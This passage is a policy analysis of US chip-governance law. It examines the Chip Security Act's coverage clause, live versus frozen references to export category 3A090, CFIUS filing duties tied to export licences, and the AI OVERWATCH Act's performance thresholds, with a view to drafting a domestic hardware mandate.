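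By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push in November to attach revised language from several chip bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the version the two chambers were negotiating. In early December the journalist Maggie Eastland, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that House and Senate leaders and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed to include the Act with minimal changes.

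At that point the negotiators expected to publish the final text within days, and Congress still had to pass it. The published text may differ from the June wording, so anyone copying the coverage clause should check the published version first.

### What each change to the coverage clause repairs

The table compares four versions of the clause. The "Secretary" is the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes BIS.

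| Version | Numbers named | What else it covers | Limits on coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 3A090, 3A001.z, 4A090, 4A003.z | Products under a successor or substantially similar number | None |
| July 2025 | Same four | Same | The Secretary may confine coverage to products marketed for AI data centres |
| August 2025 | Same four | Products under "any successor" number or a substantially similar one | The Secretary may do so "from time to time" |
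| June 2026 | 3A090, 4A090, 5A002.z and "related .z" numbers | "Functionally equivalent or substantially similar items" | Listed exclusions, and the Secretary must "routinely modify" the definition to confine it to data-centre products |

The successor wording in the 2025 versions guards against renumbering, which BIS can do whenever it reorganises its list. Without that wording, a law that named only 3A090 would stop covering advanced chips if BIS moved them to a new entry. The wording works less well if BIS splits an entry or moves some of its chips to an existing one, because a company could then dispute which number is the successor. The reference to "substantially similar" numbers would have helped in those cases.

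The original list was also incomplete. BIS had added ".z" paragraphs to nine entries in 2023, but the Senate bill named only two of them. It omitted 5A002.z, which covers encryption equipment. A manufacturer whose accelerator encrypts customers' data might have to classify it there instead of in 3A090, and could then have argued that an encryption number is not "substantially similar" to an electronics number. The June 2026 amendment closes this gap by naming 5A002.z and covering the rest as "related .z" numbers.

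The 2026 amendment also changed the similarity test from comparing classification numbers to comparing items. The 2025 version covered a product only if BIS had placed it in a comparable category. The Act can now cover a chip that is outside every advanced-chip category on BIS's list.

The amendment's clause on "substantially similar items" guards against redesign. Such a clause would probably have covered Nvidia's A800, in effect an A100 with a slower link, from its first day on sale, without BIS acting on the category. But the amendment sets no measure of similarity, and the H20 is a harder case because it combines fast memory with only about 15 per cent of the H100's TPP. An official concerned about training would have good reason to call the H20 and H100 dissimilar, while one concerned about large-scale use could reasonably call them similar.

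The equivalence clause therefore removes some of the convenience that made the borrowed definition attractive. A company with a chip just below the thresholds can no longer tell whether it is covered by checking a number. It must either wait for the Secretary to interpret the clause or risk being wrong. A domestic mandate could limit this uncertainty by having the regulator publish a list of equivalent products and applying the duty to those products only once they are listed.

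The exclusions narrow a definition that would otherwise cover too much. Paragraph 3A090.a covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, whatever its market. That includes Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for computer games with a TPP of about 5,285. The June 2026 amendment excludes products that their makers neither design nor market for data centres, which would exempt the RTX 4090. It also excludes central processors, and network switches whose main function is to route traffic. Officials could otherwise have treated some of these as "functionally equivalent" because they work beside AI chips in the same servers.

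The July 2025 version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), referred only to how companies marketed a product. Under the 2026 wording, a chip designed for data centres is covered however it is marketed. The exclusion depends on the maker's intentions rather than the buyer's use, so a buyer can still install excluded gaming cards in a data centre.

The exclusions are loosely drafted in two places. They modify the term "covered integrated circuit", but the duties apply to a "covered integrated circuit product". A court would probably read the two together, but a drafter who copied the clause should correct it. The definition also refers to data centres in general, while under a separate provision nothing in the section directs the Secretary to impose mechanisms on products not meant for AI data centres. A chip made for scientific supercomputers therefore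 seems to fall within the definition but outside what the Secretary must regulate.

The exclusions do not mention high-bandwidth memory, which BIS added to 3A090 as 3A090.c in December 2024. A stack of this memory carries one of the listed numbers, and its maker may well design it for data-centre accelerators. The power to modify the definition gives no clear way to remove it, because Congress would grant that power to exclude products that are not for data centres. The amendment therefore fixes the overlap with gaming hardware but not the overlap with memory, which could be fixed by adding the words "except 3A090.c".

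Over the three rewrites, the Secretary's power to modify the definition became an obligation. Under the July 2025 text, the Secretary "is authorized" to narrow the definition. The August draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), refers to changes that the Secretary finds appropriate from time to time. Under the 2026 text, the Secretary "shall routinely modify" the definition. Unlike a pure live reference, this arrangement takes BIS's list as the starting definition and has an official filter out what does not suit the new hardware requirement.

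A domestic mandate could use the same arrangement, preferably with a different official overseeing the exceptions. Under this Act the Secretary of Commerce would oversee both the list and the exceptions to it, so the exceptions would offer little independence from export policy. The Act also sets no timetable for the duty, so "routinely" could mean every quarter or every few years.

### Whether a law that names 3A090 follows later amendments

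None of the four versions is explicit about whether "3A090" means the entry as it stands when Congress passes the Act or as BIS may later amend it. Under a canon of interpretation, American courts normally read a reference to a specific provision as adopting its text as it stood when the legislature enacted the reference, while they normally read a reference to a general body of law as including later changes.

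The Supreme Court applied the first half of the canon in *Hassett v. Welch* (1938), an estate tax case. A 1926 clause made certain named subdivisions of the tax law apply to both past and future transfers of property. Congress later extended one of those subdivisions to new kinds of transfer, and the government wanted to tax such transfers made before the extension. The Court held that the clause referred to the subdivision as it stood in 1926, so it did not make the later additions retroactive.

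*Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019) involved a statute that refers to a general subject. The statute, passed in 1945, gives international organisations the same immunity from lawsuits as foreign governments have. Foreign governments were almost completely immune in 1945, but a 1976 statute allows people to sue them over commercial activities. When Indian villagers sued the International Finance Corporation, a development lender, over a power plant it had financed, the lender claimed the broader immunity of 1945. The Court ruled that the 1945 statute referred to the general subject of foreign governments' immunity, and so adopted the law on that subject as it stood at the time of the lawsuit.

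Neither ruling concerned an agency's category number, and it is uncertain how a court would treat one. There are reasonable arguments that the reference is fixed to the category's contents at enactment. "3A090" is as specific as a section number. Congress often writes "as amended" or "or any successor" when it wants a law to track later changes, and the coverage clause of the June 2026 amendment uses neither phrase. The 2025 successor wording proves little, because it addresses a new number, not new contents under the old one. A company facing penalties could also argue that Congress should have given it clearer warning.

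The arguments for a live reference seem stronger for this Act. The clause covers products "classified under" 3A090, and an exporter classifies a product under the BIS rules in force when it ships. A frozen reading would require BIS to maintain two versions of the same entry, one for licences and another for security mechanisms, and apply both to the same shipment. The amendment treats a violation of the Act as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act, which suggests that its drafters saw the two Acts as one system. The duty to modify the definition "routinely" also implies that they expected it to change.

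Most of these arguments would be weaker for a domestic mandate. A different agency, enforcing the law against American data centres for purposes unrelated to export, could apply an old version of 3A090 without much absurdity. A court might then return to the ordinary presumption that a specific reference is frozen. The drafters might get a frozen reference when they intended a live one, or the reverse, and companies would learn which applied only after years of litigation.

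The choice between a live and a frozen reference would so far have made little difference to processors, because BIS last changed the performance test in 2023. If BIS now doubled the main threshold to 9,600 and removed the density test, the Act would no longer cover the A100, with a TPP of 4,992, under a live reference but would still cover it under a frozen one. The equivalence clause would reduce the difference if BIS added chips, because a newly listed chip may resemble one already covered. It would not do so if BIS removed chips, because the Secretary's power to narrow the definition does not extend to a product that is plainly for data centres.

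A legislature can specify whether its chip definition follows later changes to the export-control rules by adding a few words, such as "as in effect on 1 January 2027" or "as amended from time to time". American states have less freedom than Congress to choose the second wording. Courts in several states treat the automatic adoption of future federal changes as an improper transfer of the legislature's power, so a state mandate might have to use the definition as it stood on a fixed date and update it by statute.

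### A duty on chips abroad

The June 2026 amendment applies to covered products that a company exports, re-exports or transfers "to or within a foreign country", so it does not cover a sale from a Californian designer to a data centre in Virginia. If the data centre later sold its used chips to a buyer in Malaysia, the duty would apply to that shipment. American buyers who expect to resell abroad might therefore prefer chips that already support location checks, and a manufacturer might find it cheaper to ship the same firmware everywhere. American operators would still have no legal duty to keep the feature switched on.

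Under a separate provision, nothing in the section may be construed "to direct the Secretary to" do any of six things, the last of which is to apply the Act's requirements to covered products in the United States. The Act therefore does not require the Secretary to regulate those chips, but this provision does not prohibit it.

Congress could later impose a domestic duty without repealing anything in the Chip Security Act, and if another statute already gave the Commerce Department power over domestic chips, this provision would leave that power intact. The provision doesn't grant any new power, though, and the Act's duties apply only to exports and transfers abroad. The export-control statute behind the Act has the same limit. If the Secretary tried to use the Act for a domestic rule, a company could object that it grants no such authority and cite the provision as evidence that Congress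 had considered domestic chips and left them out.

The 2025 versions had no equivalent provision, but their duties also began only when a chip went abroad or moved within a foreign country, so the later text clarifies the limit without narrowing the bill.

The information duties come closest to covering domestic companies. The Senate bill allowed the Secretary to demand records only from companies with a licence or other export authorisation. The 2026 text extends this to anyone involved in the design, manufacture, sale, physical security or distribution of a covered product on its way abroad. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, concluded in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the committee's version would impose a mandate on private companies that need no licence, because they would have to provide information on request. An American chip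 designer that never exports in its own name could therefore have to answer questions, but only about chips bound for other countries.

CBO expected the companies to have this information readily available and their total costs to stay below $214 million a year, the level at which federal law treats a private mandate as large. It forecast that BIS would need ten more employees and spend $12 million by 2031. These low figures support the case for borrowing export-control definitions, since BIS already runs similar controls on the same products. But they are a poor guide to the cost of a domestic mandate, because a regulator would have to find and supervise operators that have never dealt with BIS.

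The other measures in the defence package would not fill the domestic gap. According to Eastland, the AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict sales of advanced chips to China and Chinese companies' remote access to chips in overseas data centres, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. The GAIN AI Act, which Congress dropped from the previous year's defence bill, would have given American companies the chance to buy AI chips before sellers could offer them to China. This condition on exports would have benefited domestic buyers, but it would not have required any feature in the chips they bought.

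### How loosely a drafter can write the definition

How much an imprecise definition matters depends on what the law requires of the products it covers, and the Chip Security Act has come to require less. The Senate bill would have required covered chips to have location verification within 180 days of enactment. The June 2026 amendment allows a year and accepts several kinds of "chip security mechanism", including on-site audits, periodic attestations by a reliable company that it still controls all its chips, and location checks through a trusted server. It does not direct the Secretary to require physical changes to hardware for location verification, and it places no duty on a factory that only makes chips to another company's design.

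An exporter could therefore comply without any new feature in the chip, so the Act is only partly a hardware mandate. If the equivalence clause wrongly covers a chip, the exporter may face an inventory check or a firmware update. Under a mandate for new circuitry, the same mistake could require a redesign that takes years, so the drafter would need a much more precise definition than this one.

The Secretary may also vary the required mechanism by region and company, according to the risk of diversion. This separates which chips the law covers from what it requires of each owner. A drafter could use this to keep one broad category for all AI chips and impose lighter duties where the risk is lower, instead of writing a separate definition for each group of countries.

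Industry objected mainly to the mechanisms. According to Eastland, Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had argued that tracking chips was untested and might not be technically feasible. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where processors are. This weakens the objection for the recent data-centre chips that run the software. The objection still applies to other products under the listed numbers, including memory stacks and any older accelerators that lack the necessary security hardware. A drafter could address it by covering only products that can support tracking, but neither TPP nor performance density measures that ability.

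### Export control's procedures and a waiver for competitiveness

The June 2026 amendment gives the Secretary 210 days to report on possible mechanisms, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to issue the final rule, and it requires public consultation during that process. It also adopts export control's exemption from the usual rule-making procedures and judicial review, so companies can count only on the consultation that the amendment itself requires. The amendment requires none when the Secretary modifies the definition of a covered product. A company could comment on the mechanism before the first rule and then have its product covered a year later, without notice, because the definition had changed.

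The amendment also applies the export statute's confidentiality provision, which restricts disclosure of what companies tell the government. This protects trade secrets in a register of chip locations, but it would make the register less useful to foreign regulators or outside researchers, whom a governance mandate might be meant to inform.

The Secretary could waive any requirement of the Act after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. The waiver would require three findings, all of which must hold: that the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security interests, and that the government's other export-control powers have failed to deal with a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the Act. Congress would receive 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. Under the July 2025 draft, the Secretary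 first had to extend American jurisdiction over foreign-made chips through a foreign direct product rule, and could grant a waiver, with seven days' notice, only if that failed.

A waiver of this kind makes sense in an export law. If customers abroad can buy comparable chips that have no security mechanism, the duty may cost American companies sales without keeping computing power from anyone. A domestic governance mandate would have less of this problem, because a legislature can apply it to every chip installed in the country, whoever made it. A mandate meant to cover chips worldwide would face the problem again, and a waiver would then release American chips from the duty just when more of the world's chips were already outside it.

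## Foreign-investment screening: a domestic duty that follows the export list automatically

The Chip Security Act would apply only to chips that go abroad or change hands there. American rules on foreign investment already use the export-control list to impose a duty on companies at home. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a panel of government departments under the Treasury secretary, reviews foreign takeovers of American businesses and some smaller foreign investments for national security risks. It can clear a deal, negotiate conditions or refer the deal to the president, who can prohibit it. National Law Review's *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report* counts 347 transactions that the committee reviewed or assessed in 2025, and the president prohibited two of them.

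Most filings are voluntary, as Treasury & Risk's *Treasury Dept Enacts Final Rules on Foreign Investment* (2020) noted when the current system began. Companies often file anyway, because clearance protects a deal from later review. But filing is mandatory for certain investments in companies that work with "critical technologies". The export-control list largely determines which technologies count, and export licence requirements determine which investors have to file. The investment rules use the current version of both, so a BIS rule that never mentions investment can create a new filing duty for an American company and its investor.

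### How a chip in 3A090 becomes a critical technology

Treasury writes the regulations for CFIUS under the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 (FIRRMA). Its definition, in eCFR's *Critical technologies*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, combines lists that other agencies keep for their own purposes. These include the State Department's list of military equipment and the Commerce Control List. An item on the Commerce Control List counts only if BIS controls it under a multilateral arrangement, or for reasons of regional stability or surreptitious listening. An AI chip becomes a critical technology in four steps:

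1. The chip meets the performance test in 3A090, for instance because its TPP is at least 4,800.
2. 3A090 is an entry on the Commerce Control List.
3. BIS controls the chips in that entry for regional stability, a reason it uses for items that could upset the military balance in a region.
4. Treasury's definition includes items that BIS controls for regional stability, so the chip is a critical technology.

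A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes the licence requirements that BIS added in November 2026 as regional-stability controls too. These requirements also cover related software and technology, so the definition includes companies that own chip designs but no factory.

BIS's reason for controlling an item affects whether it counts as a critical technology, which is easy to overlook when borrowing the list. BIS controls many less sensitive products only for anti-terrorism reasons, which does not make them critical technologies. If BIS changed its reason for controlling 3A090 chips, they could drop out of Treasury's definition even if the performance test stayed the same. A new control can also bring a product into the definition. Linklaters' *“Emerging and Foundational Technologies” Update* gives the example of software that automates the analysis of geospatial imagery,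 which became a critical technology because BIS put it under a temporary classification number for regional-stability reasons.

High-bandwidth memory appears to have entered the definition the same way in December 2024. This did not cause the difficulty it would have caused under a hardware mandate, because an investor in a memory maker can fill in a form as easily as an investor in a processor designer.

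### The filing test since 2020

FIRRMA let CFIUS require filings for investments in some critical-technology businesses and left the details to regulation. Companies can file a full notice or a short form called a declaration, which should generally not exceed five pages, according to a 2019 Treasury proposal on govinfo.

Treasury at first limited the duty to companies whose critical technology was connected to one of 27 industries, including semiconductor manufacturing. In September 2020 it replaced the industry list with a test based on export licences, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Foreign Investment Declaration for Critical Technologies to Be Based on Export Licensing* explains. The parties must now determine whether the American company would need government permission to export its technology to the investor.

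Under eCFR's *Mandatory declarations*, the parties consider a hypothetical export in which the investor is the end user of each critical technology that the company designs, makes, tests or develops. The destination is the country of the investor's principal place of business or, for an individual, of nationality. If the export would need a licence, the parties must generally file at least 30 days before the deal closes.

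The parties to a deal must also check whether the target's technology would need a licence for export to the investor's large shareholders. In one of the regulation's examples, a company from "Country F" buys an American manufacturer whose technology needs a licence for "Country G" but not for Country F. A national of Country G owns 25 per cent of the buyer, so the parties must file.

Export law has many licence exceptions, which let a company ship without applying for a licence if it meets certain conditions. Only three of these exceptions count in the filing test. The three cover some basic or widely available software and technology, some encryption products, and exports to a group of close partners of the United States. So a company might be allowed to ship its chip to an investor under another exception and still have to file before accepting the investor's money.

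Treasury's regulation normally makes filing compulsory when a single foreign state owns at least 49 per cent of an investor and that investor acquires at least 25 per cent of a critical-technology business. This duty applies whether or not an export would need a licence. Another filing duty in the regulation depends on both the critical-technology category and the licence requirement.

Congress had reason to tie investment screening to export control, since a foreign buyer who could not get a licence for a chip might otherwise buy the chip's designer. It passed FIRRMA and the Export Control Reform Act in August 2018 as parts of the same defence act. Early drafts of FIRRMA would have let CFIUS review some transfers of American technology to joint ventures abroad, but after companies objected, Congress left those transfers to export control. It also set up a process for identifying "emerging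 and foundational technologies", which become critical technologies for CFIUS once BIS controls them.

When Treasury proposed the licence test in 2020, it argued that the export-control agencies had already judged how sensitive an item was for a particular country and user. Industry codes involve no such judgement, and because no agency officially assigns them, a company could be unsure which one applied to it. But under the licence test, even a start-up that sells only to American customers has to classify its technology, and may have to investigate its investor's shareholders, before it can safely accept foreign money. Treasury had also not fully updated the regulation by August 2026, when two of its worked examples still referred to the old list of industries.

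Filing counts since 2020 are weak evidence of how much the new test mattered. Companies submitted 164 declarations in 2021, the highest annual total, and 140 in 2025, according to the National Law Review. Mondaq's *CFIUS Annual Report To Congress, CY 2025* reports that 51 of the 2025 declarations were compulsory, compared with 36 of 109 in 2023. These counts leave out compulsory filings that companies made as full notices. CFIUS also began accepting declarations for most kinds of deal only in February 2020, a few months before Treasury changed the test, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

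### A Singaporean investor in an American chip designer

Suppose a Californian company designs a data-centre accelerator with a TPP of 15,000, which puts the chip in 3A090.a. A private company with its principal place of business in Singapore agrees to buy 10 per cent of the designer and take a seat on its board. Nobody from another country owns a large share of the investor. The results below are inferences from the export and investment regulations, not rulings by CFIUS.

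Before 19 November 2026, as BIS applied its rules, the designer could have exported the chip to this investor without a licence, so the parties had no duty to file. Exporters already needed licences for about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The November rule added Singapore and four other countries, for which exporters would need licences "for the first time" (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing*, 2026).

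Since that date, the hypothetical export has needed a licence, so the parties must file even if the designer never plans to send anything to Singapore. The exception for close partners does not apply, because Singapore is not in the qualifying country group. The encryption exception might matter if the designer classifies its accelerator as encryption equipment, but BIS restricts exceptions for advanced chips. The November rule also exempts recipients with an American headquarters or parent, but this will seldom help an investor, because CFIUS usually has no jurisdiction over investments by American-controlled companies.

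The table gives the result for this investor and four others that might buy a stake in the same designer. "Before" means the rules as BIS enforced them.

| Investor | Filing compulsory before 19 November 2026? | Filing compulsory since then? |
|---|---|---|
| Private Singaporean company | No | Yes |
| Singaporean company with a 25% Chinese shareholder | Yes | Yes |
| Company owned by Singapore's government, buying 25% | Yes | Yes |
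| Private German company | No | No |
| German company with a 25% Singaporean shareholder | No | Yes |

The November rule did not change the government-owned buyer's duty, which does not depend on a licence. The German company with a Singaporean shareholder acquired a duty even though BIS had changed nothing about exports to Germany.

A deal signed before 19 November but closing after it is harder to assess. Suppose the parties signed a binding agreement on 2 November 2026 and plan to close on 15 January 2027. Treasury's regulation fixes the date for deciding whether a technology is critical, usually the day of signing. In one of its examples, the government adds a product to the list of military equipment after the parties sign, and they do not have to file. But the accelerator was already a critical technology on 2 November. The licence requirement changed on 19 November, and the regulation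 gives no date for assessing that requirement. The parties could argue that the day of signing should apply to it too, but with a filing deadline in mid-December they might prefer to file.

The number of deals affected is probably small. Investors from Singapore accounted for 23 CFIUS filings in 2025 across all industries, according to Mondaq's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*. Mondaq's *CFIUS Annual Report Highlights Increasing National Security Scrutiny* reports 17 full notices for the whole semiconductor manufacturing sector that year, up from four in 2024.

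The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the new licence requirement by the risk that buyers in these five countries would divert chips, which is no reason to think Singaporean investors had become more dangerous. Treasury may have foreseen the effect on filings, since BIS says Treasury helped write the rule. Treasury might have less say next time. BIS says the Commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser, and does not mention the Treasury secretary, who chairs CFIUS.

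BIS has also warned that it may downgrade the export-control status of countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. If it removed a country from the group of close partners, that country's investors would lose an exception that counts under the filing test. They could then have to file for investments in many American technologies unrelated to AI chips.

### A licence requirement that BIS did not enforce

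The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 raises the same question for investors from almost every country. Its worldwide licence requirement covered software and technology as well as chips, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) notes. The requirement stayed in the EAR until November 2026, although BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it.

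It was therefore unclear whether Treasury's test covered an American designer of 3A090.a chips that took money from a Japanese or French investor in that period. The test is whether a licence "would be required". On a literal reading of the EAR, a licence would have been required unless the chip qualified for one of the three exceptions that count under the test. The Diffusion Rule's own exceptions, for close allies and for small orders, are not among them. The law firms that describe Singapore's licence requirement as new evidently treat the worldwide requirement as having had no practical effect. But A&O Shearman describes the November rule as reverting the worldwide requirement to a narrower one, which fits the view that the worldwide requirement had remained in the regulations.

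The practical reading seems more sensible, since CFIUS would gain little from reviewing deals because of a requirement the government had abandoned. But BIS's announcement concerned its own enforcement. It did not amend Treasury's regulation, and CFIUS enforces the filing duty. A cautious company could have asked CFIUS or filed voluntarily, but a chip manufacturer under a hardware mandate with the same wording would have had to decide whether to build a feature into a product line, with no similarly easy way to protect itself.

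The filing rule for government-owned investors depends only on the category, so applying it did not require deciding whether the AI Diffusion Rule was still in force.

### What carries over to chip hardware

CFIUS is a useful precedent for a domestic hardware mandate because it requires companies to apply export classifications even when they export nothing. Congress did this by giving CFIUS separate authority in FIRRMA, rather than by expanding the Export Control Reform Act.

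The precedent is weaker when it comes to purpose. Export control and investment screening both aim to keep sensitive technology from certain foreigners, so it is reasonable for them to use the same list. A mandate that required usage reporting from an American company running American chips would have a different aim. The licence test depends on a foreign party's country, so it could not be applied to a chip shipped from California to Virginia. The legislature would have to name a country for the test to use, and the duty would then change with American policy towards that country.

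Timing is a more serious obstacle. BIS released the November 2026 rule three days before it took effect. Companies close to signing an investment agreement could still adjust, because they only had to prepare a short form and allow 30 days before closing. A chip designer could not add a circuit in three days. Google's engineers reported in 2017 that they had designed, verified, built and deployed the company's first AI accelerator in 15 months, which they presented as fast. That chip was much simpler than an H100, so 15 months is a low estimate for a current design.

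A mandate for new circuitry would need well over a year between a change in the definition and the date companies must comply. If a live reference extends the mandate to a new kind of chip with less notice, some manufacturers will have to stop selling a product, delay one or break the law.

CFIUS can also correct mistakes more easily than a chip regulator could. In 2025 it screened thousands of deals that nobody had filed, investigated 90 and requested filings for nine, according to Mondaq. That July, the president ordered a buyer to unwind an acquisition from 2020. A regulator that found a required circuit missing five years after a chip went on sale could order the owner to stop using the chip, but nobody could add the circuit.

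The same is true when a definition covers too much. CFIUS cleared 66 per cent of the declarations it received in 2025 and asked for a full notice in another 26 per cent, so most parties with a harmless deal lost some time and legal fees. But a manufacturer that redesigns a harmless chip because of a badly chosen threshold cannot recover the cost when a regulator later agrees the chip should have been exempt.

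Treasury's practice of fixing the definition on the day of signing could help with the timing problem. The nearest equivalent to signing for a chip is tape-out, when the designer sends the finished design to the factory. A mandate could apply the definition in force at tape-out, or earlier, when the designer registers the project, so that later changes by BIS would affect only newer designs. The regulator could check the tape-out date in the factory's records.

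Designers might respond to an exemption based only on tape-out date by rushing designs to the factory before the definition changes, or by continuing to sell old ones. Nvidia's A800 used the same silicon as the A100, so such an exemption could have covered it for as long as Nvidia kept making it. The exemption would need an end date, perhaps two or three years after tape-out, when any chip still in production would have to meet the current definition.

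Duties on operators need this protection less. A data centre operator that must register its chips or report how customers use them can change its paperwork within weeks, much as parties to an investment can. A legislature could let those duties follow BIS's list automatically and still freeze the definition at tape-out for features that engineers must build into the chip.

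## Copying the performance numbers: AI OVERWATCH, outbound investment rules and the 2026 chip tariff

The foreign-investment rules let BIS define an advanced chip. A government that wants more control can copy BIS's performance measures into its own law, and American lawmakers and officials have done so in several ways since 2024. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill on chip exports to China and other rivals, combines copied numbers with a reference to 3A090. Treasury's rules on American investment in Chinese technology use the performance parameters of 3A090.a but don't depend on how the chip has been classified. A January 2026 tariff uses BIS's unit, TPP, with its own numbers.

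### Two bills that copy BIS's thresholds

Senator Jim Banks introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* in the U.S. Senate on 30 April 2026, with five co-sponsors from both parties. Much of its coverage clause comes from his earlier Senate bill, the *GAIN AI Act of 2025*.

Both bills cover a product that passes either of two tests. It passes the category test if it belongs in 3A090, 4A090 or a related entry, or is "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to a product that does. A chip passes the numerical test if it has any one of the following:

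- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2
- memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 GB/s, link speed of at least 1,100 GB/s, or a sum of the two of at least 1,700 GB/s.

The bill uses BIS's TPP and density figures from October 2023 and merges paragraphs a and b of 3A090 into one group. These figures add almost nothing to the category test today, but they would matter if BIS loosened 3A090, because the bill would still cover the chips BIS had removed from it.

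The bandwidth figures have a different origin. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Intel had told its Chinese customers that the same three limits determined when a chip needed a licence. Nvidia learned that month that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Banks's bills would make a public rule of limits that companies knew from private correspondence. Both bills would clearly cover the H20, which falls just below the TPP and density thresholds but has about 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth.

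But the bandwidth test has no minimum processing speed, so it can cover chips that do little AI arithmetic. AMD announced in 2025 that Venice, the code name for its next general-purpose central processor designed for data centres, would have 1,600 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The GAIN AI Act had no exclusion for such processors, but the AI OVERWATCH Act excludes them. Neither bill excludes network switches, whose fastest chips move several thousand gigabytes per second. To avoid coverage, a switch maker would have to argue that its product contains no "digital processing unit" or that network traffic is not "interconnect bandwidth".

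Both bills also name 3A090 without excluding memory, so they seem to cover a stack of high-bandwidth memory on its own. This is probably unintended in the AI OVERWATCH Act, which elsewhere describes such memory as a subcomponent of a covered chip.

### What each threshold triggers

Under the GAIN AI Act, an exporter would have needed a licence to send a covered chip to a company in a country of concern, or one with its headquarters or ultimate parent there. To get the licence, the exporter would have had to offer the chips to American buyers first, through a public notice open for at least 15 business days. It would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders and was not giving foreign buyers better prices.

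The AI OVERWATCH Act keeps the licence requirement but replaces the offer to American buyers with review by Congress. BIS must send the application and a set of national-security certifications to two committees at least 30 days before it approves a licence. In June 2026 Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the House defence bill. Under the amendment, Congress could block a sale by joint resolution.

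The bill also creates a higher tier of "restricted" chips. Mast's amendment would require BIS to refuse every licence to export these chips to a country of concern. A covered chip is restricted if it has a TPP of at least 21,000, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 21. For a chip first marketed after 1 January 2026, the limits drop to the TPP and density figures in the list above. This tier does not use the bandwidth figures.

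| Chip | TPP | Result under the AI OVERWATCH Act |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | about 2,370 | Covered, because of its bandwidth |
| H200 | about 15,830 | Covered |
| MI325X | 20,919 | Covered |
| B300 | about 54,000 | Restricted |
| Hypothetical chip first marketed in 2027 | 5,000 | Restricted |

The 21,000 limit is the one BIS chose in January 2026 for its case-by-case review of H200-class chips. The H200's density of about 19.4 is also just below the limit of 21. The drafters seem to have placed the upper tier just above the chips that the administration had agreed to consider for China.

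In the last row of the table, the bill would ban a new chip while leaving an older chip three times as fast open to a licence. This makes sense as an export rule because it would stop manufacturers from designing new products for China just below the upper limit. A hardware mandate would have a better reason to treat old and new chips differently, since nobody can add a circuit to a chip that already exists. A legislature could apply a low threshold to new designs and a high one to old designs, or exempt old designs entirely. It would have to define "first marketed" more carefully than this bill does, because a manufacturer could claim that a cut-down H200 released in 2027 was an old chip under a new name.

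Mast's amendment would let a "trusted United States person" ship chips to most countries without certain licences, provided that it installs no more than half of the TPP of its covered chips outside the United States. A cloud company that wanted this status would have to add up the TPP of its American data centres as well as its foreign ones, and pass an annual audit or attest to the result. The provision is voluntary, but it shows that an operator can apply the export definition to chips it never intends to export.

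### Who may change the numbers

The GAIN AI Act would have let BIS add technical parameters starting 36 months after enactment, following public notice and comment, but not remove or raise any. A chip had to meet only one of the alternatives to be covered, so additions could in practice only have widened the definition.

Under the AI OVERWATCH Act, BIS may modify the parameters as well as add to them, but under tighter political control. It must wait until 24 months after the Commerce secretary sends Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The change must not harm national security, and an interagency export committee must approve it by majority vote. Commerce must also consult the two congressional committees and update the strategy at least 30 days before the change takes effect. The bill does not require public comment. It also sets no deadline for the strategy,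 so a delay in sending it would prolong both the wait and a temporary ban on all licences for covered chips, which ends 14 days after Congress receives the strategy.

These limits apply only to the bill's own numbers. BIS could still add a chip to 3A090 overnight by rule, and the category test would probably cover it at once. The bill doesn't date its reference to 3A090, so it is uncertain whether the reference follows later changes. But the drafters probably expected it to, because they fixed the TPP and density formulas and the country lists as they stood on 1 January 2026. The GAIN AI Act left even the formulas undated, so BIS could arguably have changed the meaning of "4,800" without changing the number.

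With this combination, the AI OVERWATCH Act probably covers more chips if BIS extends 3A090, and the copied performance numbers keep chips covered even if BIS releases them from 3A090. This is what the bill's supporters want. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters explainer, notes that the measure could make it harder for future administrations to loosen restrictions on sales to China. The White House adviser David Sacks opposed an earlier version because it would constrain the president, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. The House committee approved that version by 42 votes to 2. Representative Darrell Issa warned his colleagues that "Congress is not a good regulator" and voted present.

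Issa worried that Congress's review would delay chip production, but his objection applies more strongly to a hardware mandate. If an export definition stays too broad for two years, companies lose some foreign revenue or wait for licences. If a mandate's definition stays too broad for that long, manufacturers might spend the time designing a feature into chips that did not need it.

### One defence package, two definitions

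In July 2026 Senator Banks secured the AI OVERWATCH Act's place in the Senate defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The same Senate amendment was expected to carry the Chip Security Act, according to a news report reproduced by his office (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that both bills then survived negotiations between the House and Senate with minimal changes.

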